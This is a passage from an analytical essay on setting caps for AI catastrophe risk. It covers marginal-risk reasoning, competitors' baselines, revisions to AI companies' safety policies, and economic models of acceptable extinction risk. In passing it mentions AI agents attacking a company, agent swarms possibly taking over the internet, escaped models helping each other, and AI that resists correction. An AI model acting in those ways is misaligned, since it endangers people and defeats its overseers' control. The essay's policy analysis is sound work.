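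Such news could come quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

### Choosing when nothing qualifies

Suppose rivals add 4 percentage points to the risk of every path in the four-path example. The loss from a catastrophe is still 200 units.

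| Path | Risk from the path itself | Total risk | Benefit | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0 | −8.2 |
| Slow | 1% | 5% | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 3% | 7% | 18 | 4 |
| Fast | 10% | 14% | 25 | −3 |

A 1% cap now permits nothing, so the society needs a fallback rule. The choice of fallback decides which path it takes.

| Fallback | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lowest probability of catastrophe | Stop |
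| Most benefit within 1 point of the lowest probability | Slow |
| Penalty of 200 units on a catastrophe | Medium |
| Cap raised to 5% | Slow |
| Cap raised to 7% | Medium |
| Safe minimum standard, abandoned as too costly | Medium |

Choosing the lowest probability means giving up 10 units to reduce the risk from 5% to 4.1%, which removes less than a fifth of it. Without rivals, the same sacrifice would have removed nine tenths of the risk. The expected saving is 1.8 units in both cases, so anyone who finds Stop less attractive now is responding to the proportion of the risk it removes.

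The penalty rule always picks a path. Rivals add the same risk to every path, so the differences between paths don't change and the rule picks Medium with or without rivals. But the result doesn't show that every path now exceeds the cap.

Raising the cap gives almost no guidance, because the society can choose a new cap that selects any path except Fast. A cap of 4.1% selects Stop, 5% selects Slow and 7% selects Medium. Raising the cap by exactly the rivals' 4 points might seem less arbitrary, but if the rivals add another 4 points next year, the same reasoning raises the cap to 9%.

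Bishop's safe minimum standard lets society drop the standard if keeping it costs too much. Here the society cannot meet the standard at any cost, because no sacrifice it makes alone can bring the risk below 4.1%. If nothing can influence the rivals, the society drops the standard, goes back to comparing costs and benefits, and chooses Medium. But if an agreement with inspections and concessions would end the rivals' projects, it would remove 4 percentage points of risk, which is worth 8 units when the loss from disaster is 200. A society following Bishop's rule would accept a cost above 8 units for that agreement, up to the point the public considered intolerable.

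A better fallback may be a penalty for catastrophe that the society works out before the cap fails, as climate economists do in cost-risk analysis. Choosing Slow under the original 1% cap implied a penalty of between 400 and 1,111 units. Any penalty in that range still selects Slow after the rivals add their 4 points. The society keeps the degree of caution it chose when it could meet the cap and doesn't have to pick a new number under pressure.

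### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A society that raises its cap to 5% because rivals add 4 points is applying a 1% cap to its own contribution. Several AI companies reason similarly when they judge a model by its marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists the baselines a company might use: human performance, the technology of an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models.

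Whether a model passes a marginal-risk test can depend on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The second baseline rises with each release, which allows the "boiling frog" problem, a gradual build-up of risk. Meta's framework applied its "critical" threshold only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this rule would let two equally dangerous models both escape the threshold, because the disaster could happen with either one alone.

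The discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each can therefore truthfully say that it adds just 3.2 percentage points, although any one alone would create an 80% risk. The post itself uses the analogy of a virus laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Few people would accept the excuse that other laboratories are just as careless.

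OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for lowering the company's safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make that judgment. A company would have to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies struggle to measure these things even for their own models. The total risk from misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The risk from accidents grows with the number of people exposed.

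The reasoning is weakest for loss of control. Independent risks of escape add up, as with the two developers under one cap, and escaped models might also help each other. Williams and colleagues add that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

An actor choosing among its own options should still compare their marginal risks. The society in the example can't change the rivals' 4 points, so only the differences between its paths should affect its choice. A regulator with authority over all the developers can change the total, so it should limit the total. The confusion comes from treating a developer's estimate of its own marginal risk as society's permission to proceed.

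One possible approach is a principle from other industries that Ziosi and colleagues describe, "globally at least equivalent". Under this principle, a new risk is acceptable if someone achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A developer whose model added 0.5 points would have to remove at least 0.5 points, so the total would not rise. This would be hard to audit because both figures would be estimates.

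### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's history shows how competition can weaken a cap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. People in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether that promise was ever meant to hold if competitors did not pause too.

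Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's promise to keep its own risk acceptable regardless of what others do. It explains that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

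Anthropic's new commitments to delay apply in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their level of safety. Neither commitment applies when several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless, which is the situation that prompted the change. In that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

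If every company adopted the second commitment, they could all stay careful, or they could all stay careless while each waited for evidence that the others had changed. Conditional promises can therefore sustain restraint, but someone still has to start it.

The policy does make marginal reasoning more visible. If Anthropic relies on it heavily, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk competitors already impose. These measures improve disclosure but don't limit the risk.

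### Should a careful company stay in the race?

The argument for staying goes beyond marginal risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) holds that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, partly through recruitment. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first.

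If this is right, the rivals' risk in the four-path example should change with the society's path instead of staying constant. Suppose rivals add 8 points if the society stops, 6 if it goes slowly and 3 if it takes the Medium path. Medium then has the lowest total risk, at 6%, and the society would choose it even under Roy's safety-first rule.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's estimate, sees the same reasoning as a trap. In a post quoted by TechSpot (2026), he wrote of Anthropic's staff, "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives".

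In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges safety-minded staff to quit. He notes that each American company believes it must win because only it would use AI morally, which can't be true of them all. He also rejects the argument about China, saying that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build AI safely. "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", he writes. As a decision rule, this is a cap of zero, which even Stop exceeds, but he uses it to argue for slowing down.

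The dispute is about whether a careful company that joins the race lowers the risk by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose the first developer to build superintelligence decides the outcome, and a careless developer would have a 20% chance of losing control while a careful one would have a 15% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has a 40% chance of being first, the risk is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 20%, or 18%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises both developers' risks by 3 points, the total is 21%, and the company should have stayed out.

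Both sides have evidence about these quantities, but nobody has measured them. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The gap between careful and careless developers may be small, since Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. On the other side, Bengio grants that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. CA23 (2026), in the mostly critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

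CA23 objects, more practically, that Anthropic's lead may be less than a month. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A company with a one-month lead can't provide that time by pausing on its own. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, adds that competition pushes every company, including a careful one that stays in the race, to invest too little in safety.

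The racing argument also has no built-in stopping point. If rivals would always be worse, it implies that a company should continue at a 10%, 50% or 90% risk. Amodei does not go that far. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a limit, but without a number, outsiders can't tell when the company has reached it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

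### A wrong cap or missing coordination?

If every path exceeds the cap, whether the cap is a bad one depends on whether everyone acting together could meet it. In the four-path example they could, because Slow carries only a 1% risk without the 4 points that rivals add, so the society needs an agreement with its rivals. If natural pandemics or nuclear war push the risk above a cap on extinction from all causes, no agreement about AI will remove that risk, and the cap is too low. When bad news comes late, even an agreement may not bring the risk back under the cap, so the society needs to choose a fallback in advance.

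Nobody knows how low the risk from AI would be if all developers cooperated. If cooperation cut the risk over a decade from Hubinger's 10% to 1%, the yearly risk would be about 0.1%, which is the total the treaty would allow for fifty models. If it cut the risk only to 5%, the treaty's cap would still forbid nearly everything.

Agreement would be hard to reach. Amodei's plan for slowing down has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed only to the first, which it can take alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side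 would leave the race first. But there is some demand for coordination. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

These difficulties are a reason to keep the cap and follow a fallback rule in the meantime. If a society facing a 5% risk raises its cap to 5%, the risk becomes acceptable under its own rules, and it loses its main argument for paying rivals to stop. Keeping the 1% cap and publishing the 4-point gap shows how much an agreement would have to reduce the risk. Anthropic's policy contains a weak version of this idea. When the company relies on marginal risk while the industry's total risk is high, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation, but the company decides when that condition applies.

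## What a cap costs when the benefits of AI are large

A 1% cap is easy to defend when society gives up little by obeying it. In the four-path example, a society that obeys the cap takes Slow, worth 8 units after subtracting the expected loss, instead of Medium, worth 12, so it gives up 4 units. Advanced AI might bring much larger benefits, such as cures for most diseases. If every benefit is ten times as large and a catastrophe still causes a loss of 200 units, Fast has the highest expected value, at 230 units. Under the cap, society still takes Slow, now worth 98, and gives up 132 units.

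| Benefits multiplied by | Best path by expected value | Value of that path | Value of Slow | Cost of the 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Fast | 55 | 28 | 27 |
| 10 | Fast | 230 | 98 | 132 |
| 100 | Fast | 2,480 | 998 | 1,482 |

Holding the loss at 200 units exaggerates how much the cap reduces value, because people who die can't enjoy the benefits. If the society counts the tenfold benefits only when no catastrophe happens, Fast is worth 205 units and Slow 97, so the cap reduces value by 108 units. If the loss is also ten times as large, Medium is best again and the cap reduces value by 40 units. The reduction therefore depends on how the benefits of AI compare with everyone's death, and researchers who have modelled that comparison disagree enormously.

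### Faster growth against extinction

Before estimating how much to spend on safety, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

v ≤ g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. With a growth rate of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10.

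How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high, after 40 years and a 33% total risk of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, the value reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, after 4.5 years and a 4% total risk.

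If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, and society should never use the AI at either coefficient. Jones says both risk figures are made up, but at a coefficient of 1, doubling the risk changes the recommendation from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

In the second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

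| Coefficient of risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the coefficient is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even unlimited consumption is only slightly better than fast growth. Longer lives have no such limit in the model. At Jones's discount rate, the future is worth 50 years of life per person without AI and 66.7 years if AI halves the death rate. A 25% chance of losing the 66.7 years leaves an expected 50, the same as without AI, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of up to 25%.

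Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, the source of the 0.28% limit, gives much lower figures for similar risks. Its baseline has a coefficient of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year. At a coefficient of 1 the limit rises to about 45%, and at 2 it falls to about one in 87,000. They also consider AI that is safe at first but later harms people and resists correction, killing everyone after 50 years. If there were also a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, they would accept up to a 1.2% chance that the AI is of this kind. If the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption, they would never build the AI.

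The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how the model values life today. Its results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. In the model, people today already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could give them, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, some 70 times Jones's figure of 6. If the model used Jones's figure and kept its other assumptions, the highest acceptable risk would be about 16%. Anyone who wants to use 0.28% as a cap therefore needs a separate defence of valuing life so highly.

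### Counting only people now alive

Nick Bostrom, who proposed maxipok, has examined the question from a different moral starting point. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If it cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once is better than never launching it if

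(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

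(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50% and also shows the result of waiting until the risk falls to a 1% cap.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life | Wait under a 1% cap | Expected years under the cap |
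|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 | 389 years | 40 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 | 37 years | 572 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,231 | 5.6 years | 1,209 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1,330 | 1.7 years | 1,330 |

When safety improves quickly, the cap shortens lives very little, even with 1,400 years of life at stake. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the cap shortens lives by 338 years on average, and when it falls by 1% a year, everyone now alive dies before the cap allows a launch. Larger benefits would hardly change the best time to launch, because waiting also raises the chance of getting them. If a successful launch made people immortal, the risk at the best launch time would be 19.2% instead of 18.6% when the risk falls by 10% a year.

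The model overstates the harm of a short wait. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. With the actual death rate and some allowance for ageing, the best wait in the 10% row would be roughly 15 to 20 years, and the risk at launch would be 6% to 10%, still well above a 1% cap.

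In Bostrom's model, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait in the 10% row from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The best wait is also somewhat longer for people who value an extra year less when they already expect many, and so would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or end their life. A more detailed version of the model assumes that safety research moves fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In that version, the best plan is often to finish the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

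### Why the limits differ so much

The table collects the highest one-off risk of extinction that would be better than never building the AI.

| Model | Main benefit | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, baseline | Growth of 30% a year | 0.28% |
| The same, with Jones's value of life | Growth of 30% a year | 16% |
| Jones, coefficient of 2 | Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
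| Jones, coefficient of 2 | The same growth and half the death rate | 29% |
| Bostrom, discounting at 3% | 1,400 years of life | 44% |
| Bostrom, no discounting | 1,400 years of life | 97% |

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether AI makes people richer or keeps them alive. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, so it can't justify much risk of death, but extra years of life can. Discounting explains most of the rest, since most of Bostrom's 1,400 years lie centuries away. Growiec and Prettner accept that lower mortality would favour taking the risk, but note that AI could also make other disasters more likely, for instance by designing pathogens.

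None of these models can show that AI would lengthen people's lives. Jones assumes that it would halve the death rate, and Bostrom assumes that it would cure ageing.

### Objections to Bostrom's approach

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations, for whose sake Bostrom had previously argued for reducing extinction risk. Including them can change the answer. In the 10% row, each living person loses 338 years by waiting for the 1% cap, but the risk at launch falls by 17.6 percentage points. If future people would also live 1,400 years, that reduction gives each of them 247 expected years. Counting even 1.4 future people for each person now alive would therefore make the cap better than Bostrom's best date.

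Giving future people more weight doesn't always favour caution, though. Jones tried a much lower discount rate in the case of unlimited consumption and a coefficient of 2. If AI didn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. If it halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because many later generations would also live longer. But Jones compared adopting the AI with never adopting it. If a society can adopt it later at a lower risk, most future generations get the longer lives anyway, so a large immediate risk is much harder to justify.

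Häggström also thinks that Bostrom's measure ignores what people want. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He regards overriding people's preferences at such stakes as unacceptable paternalism, even if, as Bostrom might reply, they misjudge their own interests. Neither has survey evidence on what people would accept. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but Häggström worries that policymakers will read it as advice.

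Some readers pointed out that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom treats this as a variation rather than a main alternative, but accepts that it would justify a longer delay. If the rate of age-related decline were going to drop by 90% within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would now die in less than ten years. A cap would then do much less harm, although progress against ageing has been slow.

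Other readers asked why extinction should be the worst result, since a badly aligned AI, or one serving a few powerful people, might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, Bostrom's 97% limit would fall to about 49%.

Delay also keeps most of the benefits available, at least to those who live to see them. Jones remarks that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to Jones's model and, after correcting a code error in 2025, reported cases in which some pause is better than none. Bostrom's main worry is that a pause in practice might come too early, push development into secret or military projects, let computing power build up for a sudden jump, or become a permanent ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they apply equally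 to a cap that no developer can show it meets.

### Unreliable estimates and irreversible losses

Some arguments for a cap hold even if it does not have the highest expected value. One is that nobody should risk humanity on numbers this uncertain. Growiec and Prettner list expert estimates of the probability of doom from below 0.01% to above 95%, and their own limit moves from 0.28% to 16% when one input changes. A cap at least does not require estimates of the benefits, which are as speculative as the risks.

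When the benefits include saved lives, too much caution also leads to deaths. Suppose a regulator believes that a system has a 5% risk of catastrophe when the true figure is 0.5%, and delays it for ten years. If the system would have ended most deaths from disease and ageing, the delay would cause several hundred million deaths. The cap also relies on the probability of catastrophe, which is the least reliable estimate. That unreliability is a better argument for gathering evidence before launch than for any particular cap. In one version of Bostrom's model, a launch date that depends on safety test results does better than a fixed one.

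Irreversibility favours waiting more directly, because a society can delay a launch by a year but can't undo the launch of a fatal system. Growiec and Prettner expect any AI takeover to be irreversible, so developers would have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt. Bostrom replies that the deaths of 62 million people during a year of waiting are also irreversible.

One percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from ordinary causes in 16 months. If only the number of deaths matters, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk by more than one percentage point every 16 months. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, because it also ends humanity's future, would wait even if the risk fell more slowly.

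Jones admits that the model leaves this out by treating the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for seeing a difference, since families and societies can recover from scattered deaths by having more children. But this kind of argument supports a delay whose length depends on progress in safety, so it does not justify keeping a 1% cap if the risk has stopped falling at 2%.

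### Consent and imposing risk on others

The comparison with surgery is weak in one respect, because a surgical patient agrees to the operation. Häggström would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't require it from everyone because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but his paper shows why it would be hard to get. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

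In Bostrom's formula, the level of risk at which a person should prefer an immediate launch depends heavily on their own chance of dying soon. If the risk of disaster falls by 10% a year, a patient with a 20% chance of dying this year does better with an immediate launch than with waiting when the risk is below 65%. A healthy young adult with a 0.1% chance should prefer to wait unless the risk is already below about 0.3%. Jones finds a similar division by income, since poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to gamble for it.

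A majority vote would not remove the disagreement. If the majority voted to wait, dying patients would lose a possible cure, and if it voted to launch, the minority would face a risk it had rejected. Children and future generations couldn't vote. Consent is still a good reason to take the decision away from developers. As Growiec and Prettner point out, a few company heads or political leaders may end up choosing for everyone, and they are probably less afraid of catastrophe than most people. But requiring consent doesn't determine the size of the cap, because voters might approve a 5% risk or refuse a 0.1% risk.

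The last argument is that people have a right not to have their lives endangered without their permission, even for a good cause. A doctor may not run a dangerous experiment on unwilling people, even if it would save more lives than it took. On this view, a developer who risks killing everyone does something worse than a government that fails to speed up a cure, and a strict cap protects people from that developer.

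The prospect of saving lives weakens the argument in two ways. Most of the people exposed to the risk would also share in the benefits, so the case is less like an experiment on some people for the sake of others. And a government that forbids the technology also imposes on dying patients, by stopping them from obtaining a treatment that others are willing to develop. The argument remains strong for healthy young people, who would bear the risk mainly to save the lives of the old and sick.

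Many people who accept such rights also think that enough lives can outweigh them. If a death caused by a developer counts ten times as much as a death from natural causes, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 13 years of ordinary deaths instead of 16 months. Safety research that cut the risk by one point every five years would then be worth waiting for, but not if all deaths counted equally. A higher weight justifies a longer wait, but only an absolute right justifies a cap that stays the same however many lives are saved, and that cap would be zero, not 1%.
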